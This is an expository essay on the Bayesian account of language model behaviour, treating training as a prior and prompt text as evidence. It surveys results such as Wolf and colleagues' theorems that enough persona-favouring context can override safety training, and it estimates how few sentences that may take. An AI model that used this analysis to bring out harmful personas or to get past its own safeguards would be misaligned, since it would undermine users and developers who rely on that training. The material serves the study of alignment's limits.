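# Training as Prior, Prompt as Evidence: The Bayesian Account of Language Model Dispositions

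## Trained tendencies, prompts and Bayes' rule

A large language model is a neural network that computes the probability of each possible next word or word fragment (a token) after any stretch of text. Training sets the model's numerical parameters, called weights, which then stay fixed while people use it. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way across many inputs, such as refusing harmful requests. A model trained to refuse such requests can still start to comply if its input contains enough of the right text. The Bayesian account of language model dispositions tries to describe the influence of both training and text with one piece of probability theory.

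Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how much text alone can change a model's answers while its weights stay the same. They asked models questions, gave them a task that filled up their context (the text a model has available when it writes), and then repeated the questions. After ten rounds of discussion with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated answers had shifted by 54.7%. Grok 4's answers on political issues shifted by 27.2% after it processed long texts from the opposing side. The size of the effect varied widely. Claude Sonnet 4's answers shifted by 24.9% in the discussions, and GPT-5's shifted by only 1.7% when it did its own web research. Some of this may be ordinary persuasion, which is arguably what a good argument should achieve.

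OpenAI has reported something similar in ChatGPT. *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) said that the product's safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations, where "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". The word "degrade" is a little loose, since the weights stay the same during a conversation and only the amount of text grows. Further work also seems to reduce the problem. OpenAI has since claimed over 95% reliability in longer conversations for an updated model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*, and it described more updates in *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026). An account of this behavior therefore has to explain both why context sometimes overrides training and why training can resist it for a long time.

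### Two ways to change what a model does

In pretraining, the first stage of building a language model, the network learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of books, news, code and forum arguments. The resulting base model can continue any text plausibly. To continue a forum argument plausibly, it has to keep track of who is arguing and predict what that person would write next, so it learns many personas, which are characters with traits, goals and a manner of speaking.

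Post-training is all the training that comes after pretraining, including supervised fine-tuning on sample conversations, training on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning. It usually aims to produce one character, a helpful and harmless "Assistant". In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) call this the default persona, the character a post-trained model shows unless instructed to adopt another.

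The other way to change a model's behaviour is through its input. A system prompt is text that a developer places ahead of the conversation, often with instructions about which character the model should play. *LLM Persona Unlearning* (2026) points out that a persona that hardly ever shows up under the default prompt may show up strongly once the system prompt asks for it. A prompt can also contain demonstrations, which are worked examples of the desired behaviour. If GPT-3 is given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was", its most probable next word is "Polish". GPT-3 picks up the pattern from the prompt without having been trained specifically on this exercise, an ability researchers call in-context learning.

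Prompting and post-training can have similar effects. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes an early way to get an assistant from a base model without post-training, which was to put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful Assistant in the prompt and let the model continue the pattern. The prompt did for one conversation roughly what post-training does permanently, so a single description might cover both.

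### The rule in log-odds form

Bayes' rule is a formula for revising probabilities in light of evidence. We can apply it to two hypotheses about the speaker in a text. Under c, the speaker is a ruthless manipulator, and under c′, the speaker is the usual Assistant. Both are latent concepts. A latent concept is a hidden variable, such as a task, topic or character, that the model supposedly infers from the text and that shapes what it writes next. A latent concept that is a character is called a persona.

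The prior, P(c), is the probability of the concept before any text arrives. The likelihood, P(x | c), is how probable the text x would be if the concept held. The posterior, P(c | x), is the probability of the concept once the text is in. Bayes' rule connects them:

P(c | x) = P(x | c) · P(c) / P(x)

Write the same equation for c′ and divide one by the other. The awkward term P(x) cancels and leaves a ratio of probabilities, the odds. Taking logarithms then turns the multiplication into addition:

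log [P(c | x) / P(c′ | x)] = log [P(c) / P(c′)] + Σᵢ log [P(xᵢ | c) / P(xᵢ | c′)]

In words, the posterior log-odds equal the prior log-odds plus the sum of the log-likelihood ratios of everything in the prompt. Each xᵢ is one demonstration or one sentence. Splitting the evidence this way assumes the pieces are independent once we know the concept. Without that assumption the rule still holds, but we have to compute each piece's likelihood given all the pieces before it.

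The account assigns each term a counterpart. Training sets the first term on the right, the prior log-odds (b for short). The prompt supplies the sum. Behaviour follows the posterior, because the model's output is a blend of what each concept would produce, with the posterior probabilities as weights:

P(y | x) = P(y | c) · P(c | x) + P(y | c′) · P(c′ | x)

If the manipulator has a posterior of 30%, then about 30 replies in 100 should be the manipulator's. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) uses this log-odds form for personas in Llama-3.1-8B and equates the probability of a persona-matching answer with the posterior. In the minimal version of the account, the network's inputs and outputs relate as though it stored a number for P(c), but it need not store one.

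### A worked example

Suppose a persona starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Its odds are 1 to 999, so its log-odds, the natural logarithm of the odds, are about −6.9. Each demonstration in the prompt is three times as likely under this persona as under its rival, so it adds ln 3, or about 1.1, to the log-odds. This amount per demonstration is the evidence rate. After six demonstrations the log-odds are about −0.3, so the persona is still slightly less likely than its rival. A seventh raises them to about +0.8, making the persona more likely.

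If post-training cuts the prior a thousandfold, to 1 in 1,000,000, the prior log-odds fall to about −13.8, and the persona becomes more likely than not at the thirteenth demonstration.

| Demonstrations in the prompt | Posterior, prior 1 in 1,000 | Posterior, prior 1 in 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| 3 | 2.6% | 0.003% |
| 6 | 42% | 0.07% |
| 7 | 69% | 0.2% |
| 10 | 98% | 5.6% |
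| 13 | 99.9% | 61% |

Training cut the prior odds a thousandfold, but this raised the number of demonstrations needed to reach the crossover point, where the two concepts are equally probable, by only six. Another thousandfold cut would add six more, because training divides the odds once, whereas every demonstration multiplies them by three. The crossover point is −b divided by the evidence rate. As the right-hand column shows, someone who tried seven demonstrations on the retrained model would see the persona in about two of every thousand replies and might well conclude that training had removed it.

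### Where the idea came from

According to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), Xie, Liang and colleagues were the first to interpret in-context learning as Bayesian inference, in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021). They wanted to explain why a network trained to predict ordinary documents can handle a prompt full of examples, which doesn't look like ordinary text. A Wikipedia biography goes from a person's name to their nationality to their occupation, while a prompt of examples can jump from one person's nationality, "German", straight to another person's name, "Mahatma Gandhi".

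They argue that ordinary documents are coherent, so predicting them well requires inferring the latent concept behind each one. In their mathematical model, a document is generated by drawing a concept from a prior and then running a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits tokens. The concept determines the probabilities of moving from one state to another. A network that has learned to infer a document's concept can do the same with a prompt, because all the examples in the prompt share one concept.

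The proof uses the same quantity as the worked example, the log-likelihood ratio r between a rival concept and the true concept, averaged over the n examples in the prompt. Each rival's weight in the prediction is its prior times exp(n·r). If r converges to a negative value for every rival, these weights go to zero as n grows, and only the true concept contributes to the prediction.

The unnatural jumps between examples introduce errors unrelated to the task. Xie and colleagues therefore require that, within each example, the signal separating the true concept from a rival exceed the error from the jumps. This signal is a sum of Kullback–Leibler divergences, which measure how far apart two probability distributions are. Longer examples help because they carry more signal for the same error. The theorem also assumes that the network has fitted its pretraining distribution exactly, that the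 prompt's concept was among those in pretraining, and that no concept has a prior of zero.

They then tested the theory on a small artificial dataset with five concepts and about 10 million tokens, using prompts of up to 64 examples. As predicted, accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. In-context learning disappeared when they pretrained on a single concept, which left nothing to infer. It also failed on prompts from concepts not included in pretraining. The theory fits less well with the finding that reordering the same four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%, since an ideal Bayesian who treated the examples as independent would ignore their order. Even on a dataset built to suit the theory, the networks only roughly approximated Bayesian inference.

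Concepts in that dataset are tables of transition probabilities, which have little in common with characters. *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) comes closer by modeling authors with beliefs. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author in equal numbers. One type believes the propositions in set A, another believes those in set B, and the third believes everything in both, including the contradictions. He trained a small recurrent network on 10,000 of these articles, with no information about who wrote which. A simple linear classifier could recover the author's type with 98% accuracy from the network's internal state at the fifth token.

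That is close to the best possible accuracy. If the two sets of propositions are equally large and don't overlap, and each token is one randomly chosen proposition, a perfect Bayesian would be right 97.9% of the time after five tokens. Its only possible mistake is to classify an author who believes everything as a partisan when all five propositions happen to come from one side. Andreas also steered the network towards A-type articles by setting its initial state, which worked 89% of the time. He was cautious about real models, though, whose texts still contradict themselves in ways that a single coherent author's would not.

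In AI safety circles the idea spread through *Simulators*, a long post by the pseudonymous janus (2022). As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus Simulators* recounts, writers in the 2010s had argued about whether to build agents that pursue a goal, genies that follow orders or oracles that answer questions. GPT, janus thought, is instead a simulator, and the characters in its text are simulacra. GPT is to its characters as the laws of physics are to a person taking an exam. If the person fails, we don't say that physics got the answers wrong. In the post, janus makes the link to Bayes explicit, describing the training objective as "Bayes-optimal conditional inference over the prior of the training distribution".

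But janus was describing models that had learned by prediction alone. Marks and colleagues extend the picture to post-trained models by treating post-training as selecting and refining one character from the repertoire.

### What has to be true

In the worked example, training changed the prior, the demonstrations supplied the evidence, and neither affected the other. In real models, the two might interact.

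Lu and colleagues offer some support for the claim that training moves only the prior. They found that the main directions along which personas differ inside Gemma 2 27B are nearly identical in the base model and the post-trained one, which suggests that the post-trained model inherits its characters from pretraining. However, they made this comparison for only one of their three models, and they fed the base model text that the post-trained one had written. Even if the two models have the same characters, post-training could still have changed the evidence rate.

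If training leaves the persona's prior at 1 in 1,000 but halves the evidence each demonstration adds, the persona again takes the lead at the thirteenth demonstration, as it did after the thousandfold cut to its prior. Distinguishing the two cases therefore requires other points on the curve. At ten demonstrations, the persona's posterior is 20% if the evidence rate was halved and 5.6% if the prior was cut. The difference matters because a lower prior only delays the persona, whereas an evidence rate of zero would keep it from taking the lead however long the prompt. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024) fitted curves of this kind to real models and judged post-training a poor safety measure.

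The account also requires that prompts act only as evidence. This is plausible for demonstrations but less so for a system prompt such as "You are a lawyer", because the default Assistant might follow the instruction while remaining the Assistant. Lu and colleagues observed something like this in models that took on the role of a lawyer but still introduced themselves as language models. With only two hypotheses, Bayesian updating yields a lawyer in some replies and an assistant in others, but never a mixture within one reply. A defender can add a third hypothesis, an assistant acting as a lawyer, but if defenders can add hypotheses whenever they need them, the account becomes hard to refute.

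*The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) offers a competing account, in which the default persona keeps influencing behaviour underneath any persona the prompt calls up. Its evidence includes a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B that accepted every harmful request without a system prompt and still accepted some when a system prompt told it to refuse. This result does little to distinguish the two accounts, since a strong prior combined with limited evidence would also produce partial refusal.

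Finally, the contributions of training and the prompt have to add in log-odds. A network could have a sensible prior and sensible likelihoods and still combine them badly. If they do add, a demonstration shifts the log-odds by the same amount wherever the model started, so training should shift the whole learning curve without changing its shape. Bigelow and colleagues found that demonstrations add in this way with activation steering, which means adding a vector to the model's internal activations to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Their formula's predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. Because steering is a different intervention from training, this is only indirect support for the idea that training and prompts add in the same way.

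## Why a long enough context outweighs finite training

If training and prompting add in log-odds, a long enough prompt can outweigh any finite amount of training, provided its evidence doesn't fade. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a set of theorems in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They concluded that training which makes a behaviour rarer without removing it leaves the model open to prompts that bring it back. The arithmetic is short, and the main difficulty is the underlying assumption that the model is a mixture at all.

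### The crossover point

Suppose the probability P(x) that a model gives to any text x is a weighted average of two simpler models:

P(x) = w · Q(x) + (1 − w) · R(x)

Q is the disfavoured component, which generates text as the unwanted persona would, and R covers everything else. The component weight w is the prior probability of Q (Wolf and colleagues write it as alpha). They get the two components by splitting a mixture of many text sources into ill-behaved sources and the rest, then adding up the weights in each group.

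The average applies to whole texts. Once a prompt s is in place, Q's weight in the reply is its posterior:

weight of Q after s = 1 / (1 + [(1 − w)/w] · R(s)/Q(s))

Now suppose each sentence of the prompt adds at least β to log [Q(s)/R(s)] on average, so that β is a floor under the evidence rate. After N sentences the log-odds of Q are at least Nβ − log [(1 − w)/w], and for small w the subtracted term is almost exactly log(1/w). Dividing it by β, as in the worked example, gives the crossover point:

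N* ≈ log(1/w) / β

Suppose log(1/w) = 30, so w is about 1 in 10 trillion. Nobody would ever see Q by sampling replies to an empty prompt. But if β is 10, each sentence of the prompt multiplies the odds of Q by about 22,000, and the odds reach even after three sentences.

### The theorems

To turn a shift in weights into a claim about behaviour, Wolf and colleagues score every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good) for that behaviour. A model's behaviour after a prompt is the average score of the sentence it writes next. They assume that Q's average score never exceeds some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. They also assume that Q and R stay distinguishable, meaning that after any number of sentences written by Q, the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between what Q and R would write next exceeds β.

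Theorem 1 states that, for any tolerance ε, some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, and that this prompt needs only

(1/β) · [log(1/w) + log(1/ε) + log 4]

sentences. The proof has two steps. The log-likelihood ratio of N sentences from Q averages more than Nβ, and at least one text must do as well as the average, so a text carrying that much evidence exists. The gap between the model's score and Q's score is at most 2 · [(1 − w)/w] · R(s)/Q(s), which shrinks towards zero as the evidence for Q grows. The argument adapts Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, who proved that examples in a prompt mostly identify a task the model already has and do little to teach a new one. Here the task is being Q.

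With log(1/w) = 30, β = 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives 3.4 sentences. The first three make Q as probable as R, and the remaining 0.4 cuts R's share to about 2.4%. If further training makes w ten times smaller, the required length rises by ln(10)/10, or 0.23 of a sentence. Filtering the output helps about as little. In Theorem 4, the model drafts n replies and shows only the best-scoring one. An unwanted reply is then shown only if all n drafts come from Q, but this adds just log(n)/β to the required length, which is less than half a sentence for a hundred drafts.

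Theorem 2 adds an aligning prefix, meaning text in the style of R that a developer places ahead of everything else. The prefix is evidence for R, so later text has to cancel it before it can make any headway. The theorem needs more assumptions than the first:

- Q and R remain at least β apart after any prefix that ends in a sentence showing the bad behaviour.
- R's own text favours R by less than β′ per sentence on average, which caps how much the prefix can contribute.
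- The variance of the log-likelihood ratio grows by less than σ² per sentence.
- R is always less likely than Q to write a badly behaved sentence.

For a prefix of m sentences drawn from R, the extra length is then at most

(β′/β) · m + (σ/β) · √(m/δ) + 1

with probability 1 − δ over the choice of prefix. (The printed theorem also has δ where its proof has the tolerance ε.) The first term grows in proportion to the prefix, so doubling the developer's text roughly doubles the delay. With β = 20, β′ = 30, σ² = 50 and δ = 0.1, a ten-sentence prefix costs up to 19.5 further sentences. The developer does get something for the prefix, but a fixed prefix buys only a fixed delay.

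Theorem 3 covers conversations, where the model's own replies enter the context. Early on, nearly all the weight is on R, so the replies almost always come from R. A refusal is likely under R and unlikely under Q, so each one in the transcript counts as evidence for R, just as if the developer had put it there. The user's text must outweigh all this evidence. On the same figures, with log(1/w) = 30 and a tolerance of 0.1, a single prompt needs about 1.7 sentences. If the model has replied ten times, at five sentences a reply, the guarantee needs about 166 sentences from the user, roughly half of them as a margin for chance variation. Both figures are upper limits, so the true difference could be much smaller.

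In an exact mixture, this resistance does not lower Q's posterior on average. Posterior probabilities form a martingale, meaning that the average over possible next replies equals the current value. If Q's posterior is 1%, about 99 replies in 100 come from R and usually lower it, while the other comes from Q and raises it sharply. The model's own replies therefore make most conversations safer and a few much worse, while the average posterior over many conversations stays at 1%.

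### Estimates from Llama 2

Wolf and colleagues tried to measure these quantities on Llama 2 13B chat, a post-trained model that Meta released in 2023. No one can extract Q and R from a real network, so they used the chat model as a stand-in for R and a copy fine-tuned to show the opposite trait as a stand-in for Q. For the trait "agreeableness", the divergence gave β of about 20, β′ of about 30 and σ² of about 50. For a second trait, opposition to immigration, β was roughly half as large.

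They also measured how far the chat model's predictions were from those of a fine-tuned Q as text in Q's style accumulated. In their theory, this distance starts near log(1/w) and falls by β per sentence. A straight line fitted to the first three sentences put the crossover at about three sentences. The model's behaviour, which they labelled by hand from the first sentence of each reply, changed at about the same length. An aligning prompt delayed the change by about one sentence. Across their experiments, they report 18 to 30 for log(1/w) and 5 to 20 for β. These figures come from one small family of models from 2023, and a newer model's could be quite different.

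The same procedure on the pretrained Llama 2 13B gave a β of 1 to 2, about a fifth of the chat model's. Wolf and colleagues therefore conjectured that post-training lowers w, making the unwanted persona rarer, but raises β, making the persona's text differ more from everything else the model would write. The two effects could cancel. If post-training cut w from 1 in 400 to 1 in 10 trillion and raised β from 2 to 10, the crossover would stay at three sentences.

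They left this as an open conjecture, and the evidence for it is thin. The two models received differently formatted text, which could explain part of the fivefold gap. The slope measures β only if the fine-tuned stand-in behaves like a true component of the model, and the mixture assumption itself gives reasons to doubt that it does.

### What a fixed weight already grants

No prompt can bring out an unwanted persona with w = 0, because zero times any likelihood ratio is still zero. Real models may seem unable to have this protection, because their output layer gives every possible token a positive probability, so every finite text has one too, including anything Q might write. The abstract of Wolf and colleagues' paper similarly states its claim for "any behavior that has a finite probability of being exhibited by the model".

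The theorem requires the model to contain the target behavior as a component with some fixed positive weight w. A model that treats every coin toss as fair and independent gives every finite sequence positive probability but doesn't meet this requirement for "always heads." It gives a run of ten heads a probability of 1 in 1,024, even after a thousand heads in a row, and no prompt can change that. If it had an "always heads" component with weight w, it would give N heads in a row a probability of at least w. It gives them 1 in 2^N, which falls below any fixed w as N grows. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, a lecture on the classical theory, shows more generally that two observers can each give positive probability to every finite sequence and still disagree completely about the future, however much they see.

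The requirement, then, is that P(x) ≥ w · Q(x) for every text x, with the same w at every length. This is a strong condition. The log-loss of a text is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gave it, so it is high when the model predicted the text badly. Taking logarithms of the inequality gives

−log P(x) ≤ −log Q(x) + log(1/w)

On text that Q writes, the full model's total log loss exceeds Q's by at most log(1/w), however long the text is. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives this bound for Bayesian mixtures in general. If log(1/w) = 30, the total shortfall is at most 30 nats (units of natural logarithm), or 43 bits, which averages no more than 0.1 nats a sentence over 300 sentences. A model that predicts Q's text almost as well as Q does will also continue it almost as Q would. Most of the conclusion therefore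 follows from the mixture assumption, and β determines how soon this happens.

The bound can also be tested, in principle. Suppose a model's excess loss on the n-th token of Q's text falls as 1/n^a. If a is 1 or less, the total excess grows without limit and eventually exceeds the bound. When the excess is 1/√n nats, the total passes 30 nats at about the 250th token. When it is 1/n nats, reaching that total takes about 6 trillion tokens, so no experiment could detect the violation.

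A model that broke the bound could still be Bayesian, though, because personas may come in continuous degrees, with no single one holding a fixed share of the prior. *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently* (2008) bounds the extra loss from a continuous prior over mixture weights, and that bound grows like the logarithm of the text's length. Evidence still outweighs the prior in such a model, but the formula with a fixed log(1/w) no longer applies.

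The bound is hard to reconcile with the Llama 2 figures. If the distance between the chat model and the stand-in starts at log(1/w) and falls linearly to zero over three sentences, the excess losses on those sentences are log(1/w), two thirds of it, and one third of it. They total 2 log(1/w), but the mixture allows at most log(1/w). Either w is much smaller than this reading suggests, or the stand-in isn't a component of the chat model. Wolf and colleagues give two caveats that matter here: the stand-in is only an approximation, and their formula for the distance is an upper bound.

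The β of 20 is even harder to reconcile with the theory. Because the chat model itself played R in that measurement, the divergence is also the chat model's own excess loss on the stand-in's text. This loss stayed at around 20 nats or more per sentence as the text grew, so two sentences were enough to exceed 30 nats. Yet the chat model kept behaving well, which is why Wolf and colleagues chose this version of the stand-in, trained on differently formatted text. Their experiments therefore include one case where context overcame training within about three sentences and another, with the same chat model and the same trait, where it didn't over the lengths they measured. The theory can explain the second case only if that stand-in has a far smaller weight, or none.

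Wolf and colleagues provide limited independent evidence that real models are mixtures. They found that a simple classifier could separate desired from undesired statements using the internal activations of LLaMA models, with about 95% accuracy on average across 100 behaviours. This shows that the network encodes the distinction, but not that its output splits into a desired and an undesired component. Their argument from this separation also concerns one token at a time, whereas the theorems require a decomposition over whole texts.

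Theory gives a better reason for the pretrained model. Genewein and colleagues explain that if the training data come from a mixture of sources, the Bayesian mixture is the unique best predictor. A network will match this predictor if its architecture can represent it and training finds it. Their small networks came close on artificial data. But this argument applies to networks trained only to predict. Post-training changes the objective, so a post-trained network is not guaranteed to match the mixture.

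### Evidence that runs out

The crossover formula assumes that the thousandth sentence counts as much as the first. In real prompts later material often repeats what came before, and it may count for less. Wolf and colleagues relax the assumption in an appendix. They let the evidence in each sentence decay as a power of the text's length, and they find that the total still grows without limit as long as the exponent is below 1. This is the discount exponent d. If N sentences add β · N^(1−d) in total, the crossover point becomes

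N* = [log(1/w) / β]^(1/(1−d))

| Discount exponent d | Crossover (sentences), log(1/w) = 30, β = 10 | The same after a further tenfold cut in w |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 10.4 |
| 0.75 | 81 | 109 |
| 0.9 | about 59,000 | about 124,000 |
| 1 | never | never |

Enough context still overcomes the prior in every row but the last, but the effect of training depends heavily on d. Without discounting, cutting w tenfold adds a quarter of a sentence to the context required, while at d = 0.9 it doubles the length. At d = 1 the first sentence contributes 10 and later sentences contribute nothing, so no amount of context overcomes a prior of −30. Finite training can therefore outweigh unlimited context if the network discounts steeply enough. Bigelow and colleagues fit such an exponent to real models, so the values they found matter more for safety than the theorem does.

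Evidence can also lose weight as the context grows. Genewein and colleagues trained their networks on sequences of coin tosses in which the coin's bias changed at hidden moments. The best predictor for such data allows for the chance that old tosses came from a different coin, and the networks learned to approximate it. Documents change speaker and topic too. Suppose there is a 10% chance at each sentence that Q has given way to R, and that a switch back to Q is very rare. Switching then cuts the odds of Q by about a tenth at every sentence. If each sentence favours Q by only 5%, the losses exceed the gains and Q never takes the lead, however long the text. Switching would barely reduce the effect of a sentence that multiplies the odds by 22,000. The expectation of switching also works against the developer, since an aligning prefix from long ago loses weight in the same way, and the delay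 it produces would stop growing with its length, contrary to Theorem 2.

The context window (the maximum amount of text a model can take in) sets a practical limit. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their prompts should be no longer than this window. The limit doesn't matter for prompts of three or even a hundred sentences. But at d = 0.9, the 59,000 sentences needed, at twenty tokens each, come to about 1.2 million tokens, which is more than many models can read at once. In that range the prompt can't outweigh training in practice, even though a long enough one would in theory. Without discounting, training would have to raise log(1/w) to 590,000 to move the crossover that far, and it's hard to imagine a procedure that could do this while leaving w above zero.

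The formula also gives the prior full weight. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that nine models weighted their priors at only 0.20 to 0.65 when combining them with evidence about answers to questions. If personas worked the same way, the crossover would come sooner than the formula predicts.

### Some text exists, and ordinary text

Theorem 1 guarantees that at least one such prompt exists, but that prompt could be so peculiar that nobody would ever write it. Wolf and colleagues strengthen the result in an appendix, showing that most sufficiently long texts drawn from Q have the same effect. With log(1/w) = 30, β = 20 and σ² = 50, five sentences are enough for at least 90% of such texts to bring the average score within 0.1 of γ.

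But what holds for most texts drawn from Q need not hold for most prompts, because a request for a recipe or help with a spreadsheet doesn't resemble text drawn from Q. When Q and R are about equally likely to produce a text, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the posterior barely moves. When R is more likely to produce it, the posterior moves away from Q. Wolf and colleagues' measurements are consistent with this. The two stand-ins were closer together after a neutral opening than with no prompt, and they moved apart, to a β of about 20, only once a sentence showing the bad behaviour appeared.

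A context outweighs the prior through the evidence it contains, so its length is a poor measure of its effect. A short passage full of evidence could overturn a prior that a thousand neutral turns might leave unchanged. OpenAI reports that safeguards weaken in long conversations. The mixture argument explains this only if those conversations gradually fill with text that a less careful character would be more likely to write. That is plausible for a user in distress whose messages grow darker over several hours, but it is an extra assumption about the conversations that doesn't follow from the theorem.

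### Older results on evidence and priors

In 1949, Joseph Doob gave the first general answer to the question of whether enough data makes the prior irrelevant. If data are drawn independently from one hypothesis among many, the posterior will concentrate on that hypothesis, except possibly when it belongs to a set that the prior gives probability zero. *A detailed treatment of Doob's theorem* (2018) calls this exception a limitation. It can be a serious one, because the set is negligible only according to the prior, which is exactly what is in dispute.

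How much this exception matters depends on how complex the hypotheses are. *On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) explains that the exceptional set is usually small when a few numbers describe each hypothesis. When the hypotheses are probability distributions of arbitrary shape, statisticians found examples where the posterior went wrong, and for a time many of them concluded that Bayesian methods were unsuitable there. Personas are surely closer to this second kind. Lorraine Schwartz's 1965 theorem removes the exception under two conditions. As *Asymptotic normality, concentration, and coverage of generalized posteriors* (2019) describes it, her result holds at every hypothesis as long as the prior puts some probability on hypotheses close to it, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the data can tell the hypotheses apart. This softens the rule about zero priors,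 because even if training gave one exact persona probability zero, it would be enough for very similar personas to remain available.

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins studied predictions instead. Suppose two observers with different priors watch the same stream of data, and the first gives probability zero only to events that the second also gives probability zero. Then, on data that follow the second observer's probabilities, the first observer's predictions of the entire future converge to the second's. QuantEcon illustrates the effect with two people who guess a coin's bias, one starting at 11% heads and the other at 89%. The coin lands heads 65% of the time, and after 600 tosses the distance between their predictions, on a scale from 0 to 1, has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because both people spread their prior over all possible biases and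 so gave probability zero to a bias of exactly 65%. Explaining the convergence requires another theorem.

The language model mixture satisfies P ≥ wQ on every text, so P cannot rule out anything that Q allows, and the model's predictions must merge with Q's on text generated by Q. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) draws this conclusion for Bayesian mixtures in general. *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that the condition that P rules out nothing Q allows is essentially necessary for merging as well as sufficient.

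Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not need β. In an exact mixture, the predictions must merge with Q's even if the evidence separating Q from R stops accumulating. *Remarks on consistency of posterior distributions* (2008) gives an example in which the hypotheses never separate completely and the Doob-type guarantee fails. In such a case, the predictions can merge with Q's only if R's predictions on this text have become like Q's. The theorem is therefore consistent with the last row of the table, and the behaviour changes even though the posterior stays undecided.

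If a network is an exact mixture with a fixed weight on Q, and the text continues as Q would write it, the network's behaviour eventually matches Q's, regardless of the evidence rate. Finite training can prevent this indefinitely only if the network lacks the Q component or gives evidence less weight than Bayes' rule requires. A steep discount exponent is therefore a departure from ideal reasoning, though one that developers would welcome.

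The classical results also assume that the observers agree about what the data mean. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) drops that assumption and shows that a vanishingly small uncertainty about how signals relate to the truth can leave two observers substantially apart even after infinitely many signals. A language model faces a similar ambiguity when a user quotes a villain, writes fiction or pastes in somebody else's messages, because that text may or may not be evidence about who will write the reply. If post-training teaches a network to treat such text as uninformative, it lowers the evidence rate, which the theorems take as given.

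## Training as a change to the prior

The theorems take the prior as a number that training has already fixed. Bayes' rule can also describe how training fixes it, since training examples are text, and a Bayesian treats text as evidence. After fine-tuning and a prompt, an ideal Bayesian's belief in a persona is proportional to a product of three terms:

P(persona) × P(training data | persona) × P(context | persona)

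Pretraining gives the model a prior, and the fine-tuning examples act as evidence that updates it. The resulting posterior then serves as the prior when a prompt arrives. In log-odds, this new prior, b, is the sum of the log-odds after pretraining and everything the fine-tuning examples added.

The order of multiplication makes no difference, so an example should count the same in training as in the prompt. For the persona that starts at 1 in 1,000 and gains ln 3 in log-odds from each demonstration, four examples in training and three in the prompt would give log-odds of +0.8, the same as seven in the prompt.

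Training is unlikely to match Bayesian updating exactly. The developer chooses how many times training passes over the data and sets the learning rate, which determines how far each example moves the weights. An ideal Bayesian would learn nothing new from rereading an example, but a second pass moves the weights again. A commenter on Marks and colleagues' post suggests that fine-tuning approximates Bayesian reasoning with settings that usually give each new document more weight than a pretraining document had. This leaves the weaker prediction that each training example has the same effect as a fixed number of examples in the prompt. That number might be 50, for instance, but it would have to be the same for every persona. A comment in the forum discussion *What is a good mathematical framing for 'personas'?* calls the underlying premise, that gradient descent approximates Bayesian learning,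 "strongly suspected (but not yet proven)".

The one-for-one prediction also assumes that a single character produced all the data. Suppose instead that each conversation has its own speaker, and training only teaches the model how often each kind of speaker appears. If the model starts as if it had seen 1 manipulator and 999 ordinary assistants, it would take 998 training conversations with obvious manipulators to raise the probability of a manipulator in the next conversation to one half. The log-odds would grow only with the logarithm of the number of training examples. But in a prompt, one obviously manipulative example would be enough to identify the speaker. Even a perfect Bayesian would therefore give the two kinds of example very different weights.

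### Reinforcement learning with a penalty

For one common form of post-training there is an actual derivation. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a reward model trained on people's choices between replies gives each reply y a score r(y), and training adjusts the language model to score well. Developers usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the original model, so that training maximises

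expected reward − λ · KL(π, π₀)

Here π₀ is the original model's distribution over replies, π is the trained model's, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. The number λ sets the price of drifting. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, showed that the best possible π is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. (They write λ as β.) The proof takes one substitution. The formula implies that r(y)/λ equals log π*(y) − log π₀(y) + log Z. Putting this into the objective turns it into λ · log Z − λ · KL(π, π*). Training can't change Z, and the remaining divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) reproduces the proof and describes it as a known result.

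The formula has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the likelihood. Comparing two replies y and y′ removes Z:

log [π*(y) / π*(y′)] = log [π₀(y) / π₀(y′)] + [r(y) − r(y′)] / λ

Training shifts the log-odds by a finite amount, the reward gap divided by λ. Suppose a refusal scores 4 points more than compliance and λ is 0.2. The shift is then 20 nats, which multiplies the odds of refusing by about 485 million. If we read this as lowering the prior log-odds of a harmful persona by 20 nats, two sentences in the prompt that each supply 10 nats of evidence for that persona would cancel it.

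Korbak and colleagues point out that without the penalty, reward maximisation puts all the probability on the single highest-scoring text, however slim its lead. The log-odds can therefore keep growing for as long as training continues, though they may grow slowly. With only two possible replies and gradient ascent directly on their log-odds, the log-odds eventually grow with the logarithm of training time. Ten times as much training then adds ln 10, or 2.3 nats, less than a quarter of one of those 10-nat sentences.

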